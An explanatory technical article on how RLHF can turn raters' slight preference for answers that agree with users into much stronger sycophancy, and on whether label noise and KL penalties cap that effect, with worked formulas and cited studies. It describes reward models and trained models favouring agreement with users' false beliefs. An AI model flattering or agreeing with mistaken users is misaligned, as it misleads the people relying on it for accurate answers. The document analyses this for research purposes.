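# Do noisy labels and KL penalties limit how far training amplifies rater bias?

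## How raters' choices train a model, and what is in dispute

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its answers. Raters read two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. A second model learns to predict their picks, and the language model then trains to produce answers that the second model scores highly. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, used an early version on Atari games and simulated robots, with raters comparing video clips a second or two long. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, used RLHF to turn OpenAI's GPT-3 into InstructGPT. They hired about 40 contractors, whose comparisons covered some 33,000 prompts.

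Raters respond to quality, but they also slightly favour answers that agree with the user, are longer or sound confident. Researchers disagree about whether training can turn this slight preference into a large change in the model's behaviour. One side argues that two ordinary features of training keep the change small: raters make random mistakes, which make the learned scores less decisive, and developers penalise the model for moving away from its starting point. The other side replies that averaging removes random mistakes but not a preference that raters share, and that the penalty restrains good and bad changes alike.

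### From pairs of answers to a trained model

Training usually begins with a language model that has already learned to imitate good example answers, called the *reference policy*. In reinforcement learning, a policy is whatever chooses the actions. Here it is the language model, treated as a probability distribution over possible answers to each prompt. The reference policy generates pairs of answers, and a rater records a choice for each pair.

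The *reward model* takes in a prompt and an answer and puts out a single number, r. Developers fit it to the choices with the Bradley–Terry formula, a standard way of turning paired comparisons into scores:

P(A over B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t))

The formula depends only on the difference between the two scores, called the *reward gap*. It predicts an even split between A and B when the gap is 0, a 73% chance that A wins when the gap is 1, and an 88% chance when it is 2. Solving for the gap gives the log-odds that raters choose A, ln(P / (1 − P)). *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) gives an example in which the share of choices going to one answer rises from 50% to 53%, and the gap in a perfectly fitted reward model rises from 0 to about 0.12. In practice the fit is approximate. Training adjusts the reward model to minimise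 the average of −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)) over all recorded pairs, which makes the recorded choices as probable as possible.

The size of a gap therefore reflects how consistently raters prefer one answer, and is a poor measure of how much better that answer is. If 99 raters in 100 pick A over B, the gap is 4.6, even if A is only slightly better and the raters happened to notice. Random mistakes matter to the argument because they make the choices less consistent, which shrinks the gap.

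In the last step the policy trains against the reward model. The objective is to maximise

E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where x is a prompt, y an answer that the policy π gives to it, and π_ref the reference policy. The second term is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. To compute it, one takes the answers that the trained policy gives and averages log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)), the log of how much more probable each has become. The unit is the nat. A policy that stopped giving half of the reference policy's answers (by probability) and doubled the probability of the rest would be ln 2, or about 0.69 nats, away from it. The *KL coefficient* β sets the price of movement: at β = 0.1, each nat costs a tenth of a unit of reward. Notation varies here. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk write λ for the coefficient, while Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, use β for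 its inverse, so that a larger β in their formulas means weaker restraint.

Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, used the KL penalty to keep the policy in the range where the reward model is valid, to preserve some variety in its output, and to keep the text coherent and on topic. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, add that the penalty stops the policy from collapsing onto a few high-scoring answers. These reasons mostly concern a reward model that goes wrong on unfamiliar text, rather than one that has correctly learned a preference raters really hold.

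Two common alternatives use the same kind of data. In *best-of-n*, the reference policy produces n answers to a prompt and the system returns the one that the reward model scores highest. The policy does not change, and a larger n means stronger selection. *Direct preference optimisation* (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced, trains the policy directly on the chosen and rejected answers, without a separate reward model. It uses β · log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) as the reward in the Bradley–Terry formula.

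### Label noise and rater bias

Suppose one rater has sound judgement but misclicks on a random fifth of the pairs, regardless of what the answers contain. A second rater never misclicks, but when two answers are equally good and one of them agrees with the user, this rater picks the agreeing answer 55% of the time.

The first rater's errors are *label noise*, meaning errors in the recorded choices that favour no feature of the answers. The second rater shows *rater bias*, a consistent lean toward a feature that is not itself quality. Here the *favoured feature* is agreement. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) has one entry for label noise and separate entries for two biases, the preference for longer answers and the preference for fluent wrong answers.

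The simplest model of label noise flips each recorded choice with a fixed probability ε. Christiano and colleagues used a similar model, assuming a 10% chance that a rater answers at random. Since half of random answers are correct by chance, this is equivalent to ε = 0.05. *B-Pref* (2021), a later benchmark that replaces human raters with simulated ones, flips choices directly. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), values of ε between 0.05 and 0.2 cover most real annotation noise.

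Disagreement between raters is a poor guide to ε, because it reflects hard cases and differences of taste as well as slips. When Ziegler and colleagues compared their own picks among four texts, they agreed with one another about 60% of the time, against 25% for random guessing. They agreed with their hired labellers even less often (38% on one task and 46% on another). Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that standard practice treats all such conflict as noise around a single true preference. This can hide a bias that raters share. Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023) note in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that raters' mistakes can be correlated. Mistakes that many raters share and that favour one feature are rater bias, even if each rater would call them slips. An early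 case may be the summarising models that Ziegler and colleagues trained, which learned to copy whole sentences from the source text. One explanation they offer is that some labellers used copying as a quick sign of accuracy.

Studies have found that raters favour answers that agree with the user by a few percentage points, with large differences between datasets. For *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 describe 15,000 pairs of answers from a public Anthropic dataset by 23 features, then fitted a regression to see which features predicted the human choice. A single feature changed the probability that an answer was preferred by up to about 6 percentage points, all else equal. Matching the user's views was consistently among the most predictive features, though truthfulness also made an answer more likely to be preferred.

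*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026), a newer study from Meta, scored how strongly each answer in three datasets validated the user. Raters preferred the more validating answer more often than the less validating one, by 10.6 percentage points in the Anthropic data, 8.6 in Chatbot Arena (votes by users of a public website) and only 1.5 in Community Alignment (annotators in five countries). Most often the two answers tied on validation. Excluding ties, raters preferred the more validating answer about 59%, 59% and 52% of the time. These figures overstate rater bias in the strict sense, because they do not hold quality equal and much of the preference appeared where the user was right and agreement was appropriate. On invalid moral or interpersonal claims, where agreement is harder to defend, the gap was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena and slightly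 negative in Community Alignment.

### Frozen noise and fresh noise

Random error can enter at two different times, with different effects. Label noise enters while the reward model is being trained. In the simplest set-up, the developer then holds the reward model fixed, so its errors don't change. An answer that scores too high at the first step of policy training scores too high by the same amount at the last. Such noise is *frozen*, and the policy can learn to exploit it.

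*Fresh* noise is a new random error added to each reward while the policy is learning. It can arise when a language model acts as judge and its verdict on the same answer varies from one call to the next. These errors tend to cancel over many answers, but a consistent bias in the judge does not. Bhattacharjee and colleagues studied this kind of bias by training a small Llama model against judges whose written instructions stressed values such as supportiveness and empathy.

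Some training falls between frozen and fresh noise. In one version of their method, Ziegler and colleagues kept collecting labels on the current policy's answers and retrained the reward model 19 times, so its errors could change between rounds. The argument for a cap on bias is mainly about frozen noise, so evidence that training tolerates fresh noise does not settle it.

### The argument for a cap, and the reply

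Suppose 90 raters in 100 prefer answer A, and one in five recorded choices flips at random. A loses 18 votes and gains 2, so the recorded split is 74 to 26. Random flips always cost the larger side more votes than it gains, so every split moves toward even and every reward gap shrinks. This is *flattening*, and the flip rate ε determines its exact size. Flattening also shrinks raters' lean toward agreement, which is small to begin with.

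The policy can still get more reward by agreeing more often, but the KL penalty subtracts β for each nat it moves from the reference model. The optimal policy has an exact formula, in which the shift in the odds of agreeing depends only on the reward gap divided by β. Label noise shrinks the gap and a stronger penalty raises β, so both reduce the shift. Neither requires the developer to know which feature the raters favour, or even that they favour one. If the lean in the data is also only a few points, as the measurements suggest, it is reasonable to expect a modest effect.

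Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk respond to the objection that a bias shared by some raters would be lost among very many labels. If a fraction f of the labels comes from raters whose preference has shifted by δ, the overall preference shifts by f × δ. For example, if a fifth of the labels carry a 15-point bias, the whole dataset has a 3-point bias, whether it contains a thousand labels or a million. Independent errors that centre on the true preference, by contrast, average out as labels accumulate. The paper is about a hypothetical cause, raters under sustained stress, and its numbers are illustrative, but the arithmetic applies to any shared bias.

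Reward models seem robust to random labeling errors. In *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026), a reward model trained with 25% of its labels randomly corrupted scored 0.804 on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, and remained competitive with one trained on clean labels. When all the labels were random, the score fell to 0.532, close to chance.

Averaging alone does not answer the argument, because more labels only give a more precise estimate of the 74-to-26 split and do not restore the original 90 to 10. The reply must add that flattening also shrinks the gaps that come from real differences in quality. A developer who wants the model to improve must still let it change in response to those smaller gaps, which also lets it change in response to the raters' lean.

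The KL penalty likewise grows with distance from the reference policy, whatever the reason for the movement. Its protection depends on its strength, and Halpern and colleagues warn that when the penalty is weak, even a small reward gap can shift a large amount of probability. The gap may also be larger than expected from the labels, since *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) raises the possibility that reward models turn modest leans in their training data into stronger preferences. Both sides can accept that noise flattens rewards and that a penalty limits movement, but they disagree about how much room for bias remains once a developer has allowed enough movement for the training to be useful.

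### A running example

In a simple hypothetical case, two kinds of answer are equally good and differ only in whether they agree with the user.

| Quantity | Value |
|---|---|
| Raters' choices between an agreeing and a non-agreeing answer of equal quality | 55 to 45 for the agreeing answer |
| Share of the reference policy's answers that agree | 10% |
| KL coefficient β | 0.1 |
| Flip rate ε, when labels are noisy | 0.2 |

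The 55-to-45 lean is consistent with the effect of up to 6 points that Sharma and colleagues found for a single feature. After raters choose 55 to 45, the flips reverse one in five recorded choices at random. The starting share of 10% is an assumption, low enough to leave agreement plenty of room to grow.

The other two values favour the argument for a cap. A flip rate of 0.2 is at the top of the range in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*. *RLBFF* (2025), a paper on training with human feedback, reports trying KL penalty coefficients of 0.01 and 0.05 for the policy and getting the best results with 0.01, a tenth of the example's value. That comparison is rough, because a coefficient's effect depends on the scale of the rewards. The example's rewards are in Bradley–Terry units, so a gap of 1 always means preference odds of e to 1, or about 2.7 to 1.

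## How a small lean becomes a large change in behaviour

The raters in the running example choose the agreeing answer 55 times in 100. A reward model that fits their choices exactly gives agreeing answers a bonus of ln(55/45), or about 0.2, over non-agreeing answers of equal quality. The effect on the trained model depends on the bonus's size relative to β.

### The optimal policy under a KL penalty

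The training objective, reward minus β times the KL divergence, has an exact solution for each prompt:

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

The optimal policy multiplies the reference policy's probability for each answer by exp(r/β), then divides by Z(x) so that the probabilities add up to 1. Higher-scoring answers therefore gain probability at the expense of lower-scoring ones. This is commonly called a tilt, and *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) describes it as an exponential tilt of the starting policy.

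At the optimum, moving a little probability from one answer to another cannot improve the objective. Raising π(y) slightly changes the objective by r(y) − β · (ln(π(y)/π_ref(y)) + 1) per unit of probability, so this quantity must be the same for every answer. Therefore ln(π(y)/π_ref(y)) equals r(y)/β plus a constant, and taking exponentials gives the formula.

*Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (2026) contains another proof, which also establishes that the solution is unique. For any policy π, the objective equals

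β · ln Z − β · KL(π ‖ π*)

The first term does not depend on π, and the second is zero only when π equals π*, so maximising the objective means bringing π as close as possible to π*. The reward model, the reference policy and β therefore determine the policy that training moves towards.

Z cancels out of the ratio of two answers' probabilities, so their odds are the reference policy's odds multiplied by exp(reward gap / β). Likewise, if the rewards of answers with and without a favoured feature differ only by a fixed bonus b, the odds of that feature are multiplied by exp(b/β).

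### The running example without noise

The reference policy agrees in 10% of its answers, so the odds of agreement are 1 to 9. At β = 1, training multiplies those odds by exp(0.2), or 1.22, and the share of agreeing answers rises to about 12%. With the same raters and the same choices, lowering β to 0.1 multiplies the original odds by exp(2), or about 7.4, and the share rises to about 45%.

The *amplification factor* is this change divided by the raters' own lean. The policy's log-odds of agreeing shift by b/β and the raters' lean is b, so the factor is 1/β. By this measure, training amplifies the lean only when β is below 1. At β = 1 the shift equals the lean, and at higher values it is smaller.

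| KL coefficient β | Amplification factor | Odds of agreeing multiply by | Share of answers that agree (from 10%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 1.11 | 11% |
| 1 | 1 | 1.22 | 12% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 1.49 | 14% |
| 0.1 | 10 | 7.4 | 45% |
| 0.05 | 20 | 55 | 86% |
| 0.01 | 100 | about 520 million | over 99.99% |

Label noise lowers the factor because it shrinks b before policy training begins. The β = 1 threshold holds only for rewards in Bradley–Terry units, because dividing every reward by 10 has the same effect on the optimal policy as multiplying β by 10.

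Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk derive the same multiplier by comparing the optimal policy trained on biased choices with the one trained on unbiased choices. Real differences in quality appear in both policies and cancel, leaving only the effect of the bias. Their example of a three-point shift has a gap of 0.12, which multiplies the odds of the favoured answer by about 3.3 when β = 0.1.

### Raters' preferences raised to a power

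Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, prove a version of this result for a prompt with two possible answers. If a share p of raters prefers answer y, the optimal policy is

π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y) · p^(1/β)

The result follows from the tilt because, in a fitted Bradley–Terry model, the values of exp(r) for the two answers are in the ratio p to 1 − p. According to Slocum and colleagues, developers typically choose β between 0.01 and 0.1, which raises the raters' preferences to between the 10th and 100th power. In their example, 80% of raters prefer one answer and β is 0.1. If the reference policy gives both answers equally often, the optimal policy gives the preferred one 99.9999% of the time. The 45% in the running example comes from the same arithmetic, with a weaker preference and a reference policy that starts at 10%.

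Without a KL penalty, the size of the preference stops mattering. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a 51-to-49 split, where a policy that only maximises reward would always give the majority's answer.

Both papers are mainly about the loss of minority opinions, so they compare the trained policy with the raters' split. Xiao and colleagues show that, for two answers, the optimal policy reproduces the split when β = 1 and the reference policy is uniform, though a real language model's never is. In the running example at β = 0.1, the model agrees 45% of the time and the raters chose agreement 55% of the time, so the model has not overshot the raters' split. It would overshoot if β fell below about 0.084.

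Matching the split among raters makes sense for a contested political question, where the aim is to represent the spread of opinion, but less sense for a favoured feature. If raters slightly prefer the answer that agrees with the user when two answers are equally good, that does not mean they want a model that agrees 55% of the time. The amplification factor therefore measures the change from the reference policy.

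Work by Slocum and colleagues suggests that raising β to limit the amplification of bias could make answers worse. They split the KL penalty into a bonus for variety, with weight α, and a penalty for answers that are improbable under the reference policy, with weight β. In ordinary training, α equals β. At α = 1, the policy no longer raises the raters' preferences to a high power. They trained versions of a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model with β at 0.1 and α from 0.1 to 1.1, and found that quality was best at intermediate values of α and fell at the high end. They suggest that noisy data may be part of the reason. When raters disagree because some of them made mistakes, exaggerating the majority's choice corrects the mistakes, much as a majority vote does, but it also strengthens any lean the raters share.

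### When rewards vary within each group

The fixed bonus is a simplification, because agreeing answers vary in quality and their rewards vary accordingly. Shapira and colleagues analyse the general case. The formulas below use the KL coefficient, which is the inverse of their β, so a β of 10 in their paper is 0.1 here.

Let g equal 1 when an answer has the favoured feature and 0 when it does not. They prove that

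E_π*[g] − E_ref[g] = Cov_ref(g, exp(r/β)) / Z

where the left side is the change in the feature's share of answers, and Z is the average of exp(r/β) over the reference policy's answers. The proof substitutes the formula for π* into the first average and collects terms. Everything on the right side concerns the reference policy. In principle, a developer can sample answers from the untrained model, score them, and work out which way training will push the feature.

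For a yes/no feature that appears in a share p of the reference policy's answers, the change becomes

p(1 − p) · (m₁ − m₀) / Z

Here m₁ is the average of exp(r/β) over reference answers with the feature, and m₀ is the average over those without it. The feature becomes more common exactly when m₁ is larger than m₀. In the running example at β = 0.1, we can set the reward for non-agreeing answers to 0, so m₀ = 1, m₁ = 7.4 and Z = 1.64. The formula gives an increase of 0.09 × 6.4 / 1.64, or 35 percentage points, which takes agreement from 10% to 45%, as before.

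The factor p(1 − p) is the variance of the feature under the reference policy. It is largest when half the answers have the feature, and zero when all or none do. This kind of training only reweights answers that the reference policy already gives, so if a model always corrects a particular false claim, there are no answers agreeing with it to promote. Shapira and colleagues therefore expect little amplification where the model stays confident in its own knowledge regardless of what the user believes.

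The reference policy's average rate of agreement does not by itself determine how much training increases that rate. The running example assumes that the reference policy agrees 10% of the time on every prompt. If it instead always agreed on a tenth of prompts and never on the others, the average would still be 10%, but the optimal policy would agree no more often than the reference policy.

A low starting share gives less protection as the penalty weakens, because Z also depends on p. At β = 0.1, a feature that starts in 1% of answers rises to only 7%. At β = 0.01, a feature that starts in one answer in a million ends up in more than 99% of answers. Real training samples a limited number of answers and might never include one so rare, so the formula exaggerates the danger in such cases.

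### Average rewards and rare high scores

A simpler condition is available when the tilt is weak, meaning that β is large compared with the differences in reward. In that case exp(r/β) is close to 1 + r/β, and the change in the feature's share is approximately

p(1 − p) · (mean reward gap) / β

where the mean reward gap is the average reward of answers with the feature minus the average reward of those without it. At β = 1, this predicts that agreement in the running example rises to 11.8%, against an exact value of 12.0%. At β = 0.1 it predicts 28%, well short of the exact 45%.

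Shapira and colleagues prove that if the covariance between the feature and the reward is positive on average across prompts, the feature becomes more common for every β above some threshold. A very strong penalty makes the increase small but does not eliminate it.

Below the threshold, the direction can change because the exponential weights the highest rewards so heavily that a few exceptional answers can outweigh the average. Shapira and colleagues construct a case of this kind. As a numerical example, suppose every agreeing answer has a reward of 1, while 99% of non-agreeing answers have a reward of 0 and 1% have a reward of 2. Agreeing answers score much better on average, and at β = 1 agreement rises from 10% to 22%. At β = 0.1, the rare answers with a reward of 2 dominate, and agreement falls to 0.05%. Training lowers agreement instead of raising it when β is below about 0.22.

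Strong optimisation can also increase agreement when correction scores better on average, if a few agreeing answers score extremely highly. The highest-scoring answers matter more as the KL coefficient β falls, so stronger optimisation does not always produce more of what the raters favour on average.

Best-of-n follows a similar rule. Let U be the share of reference answers that score no higher than a given answer. Shapira and colleagues prove that best-of-n changes the feature's share by n times the covariance between g and U^(n−1). U depends only on an answer's rank, so the size of the reward gap matters only where it changes the ranking. In the simplest version of the running example, where all answers are equally good, best-of-n picks an agreeing answer whenever the n draws include one. That happens 34% of the time with 4 draws and 81% with 16. Real answers differ in quality, which would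 weaken the effect because a better non-agreeing answer could outrank an agreeing one.

### From raters' choices to the reward gap

The results so far take the reward model as given. Shapira and colleagues connect it to the raters using *mixed pairs*, in which one answer agrees with the user's false belief and the other corrects it. They take the log-odds that raters prefer the agreeing answer in each pair, then average over pairs drawn from the reference policy. If the reward model can match the raters' choices exactly, this average equals the mean reward gap. In the running example, both are 0.2.

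The statistic measures a lean towards agreeing with whatever the user has said, rather than towards any particular opinion. It can be positive for prompts on both sides of a debate, so a dataset that balances the two sides can still teach a reward model to favour agreement. Shapira and colleagues conjecture, but do not test, that the lean is strongest when the person who wrote a prompt also judges the answers, since that person may believe the mistake in it.

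Raters can choose agreeing answers more often than correcting ones even when the average log-odds favour correction. Suppose that nine in ten agreeing answers beat a correcting answer 60 to 40, while the remaining tenth are so poor that they lose 99 to 1. Raters then choose the agreeing answer in 54% of mixed pairs, but its average log-odds are slightly negative, because the log-odds of a 99-to-1 loss are about eleven times as large as those of a 60-to-40 win. A survey of only how often raters prefer agreement therefore does not establish whether the mean reward gap is positive or negative.

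The mean gap is also not enough to predict what training will do at realistic penalties. In this case it is negative, and agreement does fall if β is above about 10. At β = 0.1, however, the poor agreeing answers almost disappear, the decent ones become much more likely, and agreement rises from 10% to 85%. The mean gap is a useful guide when β is high enough to keep optimisation weak, but the β that developers typically choose can be far lower.

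A reward model that cannot match the raters' choices exactly adds further uncertainty. Shapira and colleagues give an example with four answers in which the mixed-pair statistic is clearly positive (0.32) but the mean reward gap is slightly negative (−0.07). They also prove that the gap must be positive if the statistic is large enough compared with the reward model's average error on mixed pairs. This condition is hard to meet when the lean is small. If all the preference probabilities lie between 10% and 90%, a 55-to-45 lean guarantees a positive gap only when the average error is below about 1.8 percentage points. With a larger error, the gap may still be positive, but the proof no longer guarantees it.

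### Where real training departs from the formulas

Shapira and colleagues assume that the reward model has learned from infinitely many comparisons and can give any score to any answer, and that training reaches the optimal policy exactly. Real reward models learn from finite data, and real policies are neural networks that train for a limited time. Shapira and colleagues acknowledge that both approximations could change the predicted amount of amplification.

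*Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) expresses the difference between a trained model and a target as the sum of two parts, how far the model is from the optimal policy and how far the optimal policy is from the target. More data can shrink the first part under suitable conditions, but may not change the second. The optimal policy has the amplification factor of 1/β, so better training brings the model closer to that amplification.

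Stopping training early usually leaves the policy short of the optimum, so it shifts less than the formula predicts. Xiao and colleagues similarly argue that early stopping can reduce the bias they study but cannot remove it, because the policy is still moving toward a biased target.

The shift could also be larger if the network cannot represent the optimal policy. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that training such a network at small β may settle on a few answers, because a language model can more easily learn to put all its probability on one high-scoring answer than to spread it correctly over many. The policy will then have more of the favoured feature than the formula predicts if those answers happen to share it, and less if they don't. This prediction is qualitative and assumes rewards that only distinguish valid from invalid answers, so it may not carry over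 to the graded rewards of a preference model.

### Tests on public reward models

Shapira and colleagues also measured how often existing reward models favour agreement with a mistaken user. They added pressure from the user to factual questions from benchmarks such as TruthfulQA and TriviaQA. In some prompts the user suggests a wrong answer but admits to being unsure, and in others the user challenges the model's previous answer and asks whether it is sure.

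Each prompt had 128 answers, 64 generated with an instruction to support the user's stance and 64 with an instruction to put factual accuracy first. Three public reward models trained on human comparisons, with between 0.4 and 7 billion parameters, then scored the answers.

Correcting answers scored higher on average on most prompts, but agreeing answers scored higher on roughly 30–40% of them. That share was similar across the three reward models and slightly higher when the user challenged a previous answer. The result fits Sharma and colleagues' finding that raters reward both truthfulness and agreement.

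Part of the measured gap may come from style. The two instructions probably changed the tone of the answers as well as their content, and reward models may give higher scores to answers that sound encouraging or assertive. Shapira and colleagues did not control for length or sentiment. A preference for an encouraging tone could still be a rater bias, but it would be different from a preference for agreement.

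They then tested whether the gap predicts behaviour. They split the prompts into those where agreement scored higher and those where correction did, and applied best-of-n to an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model that had not yet been through RLHF. As n increased, the selected answers agreed with the user's mistake more often in the first group and less often in the second.

The answers used to sort the prompts came from different models, so the gap carried over from one model's answers to another's. However, the same reward model did both the sorting and the selecting, so some agreement between the two steps is likely. The test also starts with finished reward models, so it supports the link from reward gap to behaviour, but only the theorems support the link from raters' choices to reward gap.

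Shapira and colleagues also compared the Llama model with a public version trained with RLHF using PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. The RLHF version agreed with users' mistakes more often over the full set of prompts. Amplification would produce a change in this direction, but the comparison covers only one pair of models and does not isolate the effect of the reward gap from everything else that changed in training.

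## How random noise flattens the reward model

The calculations so far assume the data record every rater's choice correctly. Random label flips shrink every reward gap toward zero, by an amount that depends on the flip rate and the size of the gap.

### The flip formula

Let p be the probability that raters prefer answer A to answer B, and suppose that each choice flips with probability ε before it reaches the dataset. A can win the recorded comparison in two ways. Either the rater preferred A and the label survived, with probability (1 − ε)p, or the rater preferred B and the label flipped, with probability ε(1 − p). Adding these gives the recorded preference:

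p' = ε + (1 − 2ε)p

Subtracting one half from both sides gives p' − 1/2 = (1 − 2ε)(p − 1/2), so flips shrink every split's distance from 50/50 by the same factor. Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026) write the model in this form in *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, with w = 1 − ε as the probability that a label is reliable.

A reward model that fits the recorded choices exactly has a gap of ln(p' / (1 − p')). Near an even split, log-odds are about four times the distance from one half, so noise also multiplies a small gap by about 1 − 2ε, leaving about 60% of it at ε = 0.2. Noise caps large gaps at ln((1 − ε)/ε), because p' cannot exceed 1 − ε. At ε = 0.2 the cap is about 1.39, even if every rater prefers A.

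In the running example, a flip rate of 0.2 turns the raters' 55-to-45 split into 53 to 47, and the bonus for agreement falls from 0.20 to 0.12. At β = 0.1, the optimal policy multiplies the odds of agreeing by exp(1.2), or 3.3, compared with 7.4 without noise. Agreement rises from 10% to about 27% instead of 45%.

Developers can't undo this by picking out the wrong labels one at a time, at least when the preference is this small. Luo and colleagues prove a limit on how well any method can tell a flipped label from a correct one, given a single label for the pair and equal odds that it is flipped or correct. At a gap of 0.2, even the best possible test is wrong 45% of the time when it knows the raters' true preference, because a vote against a 55-to-45 preference is nearly as likely to be a sincere minority view as a mistake.

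### How much noise would stop amplification

Without noise, the amplification factor is 1/β. With noise, for small leans, it is about

(1 − 2ε) / β

so the policy's shift is no larger than the raters' lean only if ε is at least (1 − β)/2. At β = 0.1 that means a flip rate of 0.45, and at β = 0.01 it means 0.495. The table applies the formulas to the running example at β = 0.1. Its figures are arithmetic from the model, not measurements of trained systems.

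| Flip rate ε | Recorded split | Bonus for agreement | Ceiling on any gap | Amplification factor | Share of answers that agree (from 10%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 55 to 45 | 0.20 | none | 10 | 45% |
| 0.05 | 54.5 to 45.5 | 0.18 | 2.94 | 9 | 40% |
| 0.1 | 54 to 46 | 0.16 | 2.20 | 8 | 36% |
| 0.2 | 53 to 47 | 0.12 | 1.39 | 6 | 27% |
| 0.3 | 52 to 48 | 0.08 | 0.85 | 4 | 20% |
| 0.4 | 51 to 49 | 0.04 | 0.41 | 2 | 14% |
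| 0.45 | 50.5 to 49.5 | 0.02 | 0.20 | 1 | 12% |

Noise strong enough to stop amplification also destroys most of what the developer wanted from the data. At ε = 0.45, a unanimous preference produces a reward gap of only 0.20, the same gap that the slight lean toward agreement produces in clean data.

Real flip rates are probably well below that level. Suppose two raters hold the same view of every pair, and each independently mislabels a pair with probability ε. Their labels agree with probability (1 − ε)² + ε², which is 68% at ε = 0.2 and only 50.5% at ε = 0.45. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) cites agreement of about 63% between Anthropic's researchers and its crowd workers, and about 73% among OpenAI's labellers. If random errors caused all the disagreement, the flip rates would be about 0.25 and 0.16.

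*Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) found less agreement. In its experiment, 50 online participants compared answers from Anthropic's public preference dataset, and their choices matched the existing labels only 56% of the time. The same calculation gives a flip rate of about 0.33. With that flip rate, the amplification factor is still about 3.5 at β = 0.1. All three flip-rate estimates are likely too high, because not all disagreement comes from slips.

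Wang and colleagues also looked for wrong labels directly. They trained ten reward models on the Anthropic data and averaged the gaps between the models' scores for the chosen and rejected answers in each training pair. In about a quarter of the pairs, the rejected answer scored higher on average. Retraining on the most doubtful pairs with their labels reversed gave better accuracy on held-out data than training on the original labels. Some of the pairs were therefore probably mislabelled, although models that share the raters' leanings might also score the rejected answer higher when a correct label goes against those leanings.

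### Large gaps shrink more than small ones

The ceiling makes flattening uneven. At ε = 0.2, a slight lean keeps more of its size than a clear preference does:

| Gap without noise | Raters' split | Gap at ε = 0.2 | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 55 to 45 | 0.12 | 60% |
| 1 | 73 to 27 | 0.57 | 57% |
| 2 | 88 to 12 | 0.99 | 49% |
| 3 | 95 to 5 | 1.22 | 41% |
| 5 | 99.3 to 0.7 | 1.36 | 27% |

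Noise can therefore give a subtle bias more weight relative to a clear difference in quality. A 0.2 bonus for agreement is a fifteenth of a quality gap of 3 in clean data, but about a tenth after the flips.

How much of this holds in a real reward model is uncertain, because flipped choices no longer fit the Bradley–Terry formula exactly. Suppose A beats B by a gap of 1.5 and B beats C by 1.5, so A beats C by 3. With a flip rate of 0.2, the two smaller gaps become 0.80 each and the large one becomes 1.22. A reward model that gives each answer a single score can only approximate these three gaps, because its gap between A and C has to equal the sum of the other two, which is 1.60.

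The compromise can remove the relative gain altogether. For example, answers might be good or poor, and might agree with the user or not, with quality worth 3 and agreement worth 0.2. If raters compare every pair of these four kinds of answer equally often, and the reward model can learn only one bonus for quality and one for agreement, the best fit at ε = 0.2 is about 1.22 for quality and 0.083 for agreement. Both are about 41% of their original size. Pairs that differ greatly in quality pull the agreement bonus down, because their recorded split is already close to the ceiling and hardly changes if one answer also agrees with the user. With a bonus of 0.083, agreement in the running example would reach 20% instead of 27%.

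If most pairs compared answers of equal quality, the fitted bonus would be closer to 0.12. Wang and colleagues report that most of the pairs they studied showed only weak preferences, because both answers usually come from the same model. But when nearly all gaps between answers are small, noise shrinks them by about the same factor, so the bias grows only slightly relative to quality.

The flip model also assumes that raters make mistakes equally often on every pair. They may make more on close calls, which would flatten a subtle bias more than a clear quality difference. If the flip rate were 0.4 on close pairs and 0.05 on clear ones, a lean of 0.2 would keep only a fifth of its size, while a gap of 3 would keep about three quarters. The argument that noise caps amplification is therefore stronger if mistakes are concentrated on close calls than if they are uniform.

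Wu tested whether it matters which pairs are mislabeled by swapping 30% of the labels in the Anthropic data, either on the pairs with the largest reward gaps or on those with the smallest. Swapping labels on the small-gap pairs nearly destroyed the reward signal, while swapping them on the large-gap pairs left it largely intact. In the smaller of the two reward models, errors on small-gap pairs flipped the model's preference on 40% of pairs, almost as many as when half of all labels were swapped at random (44%). Errors concentrated on small-gap pairs therefore do more damage than you would expect from the overall flip rate, and they damage useful distinctions as well as biases.

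### Measurements of flattening

Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024), in *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, flipped labels in four public preference datasets by swapping the chosen and rejected answers with a fixed probability. They then trained reward models with between 350 million and 7 billion parameters on the altered data. With 30% of labels flipped, the models kept between 78.9% and 95.4% of their peak accuracy on held-out pairs. The lowest figure came from a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on the Anthropic data, and the highest from a 1-billion-parameter model on both UltraFeedback and LMSYS.

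These percentages slightly overstate the models' robustness, because guessing already gets half the pairs right. A reward model with a peak accuracy of 65% would keep 77% of that accuracy by guessing. Most of the results are still far above that level.

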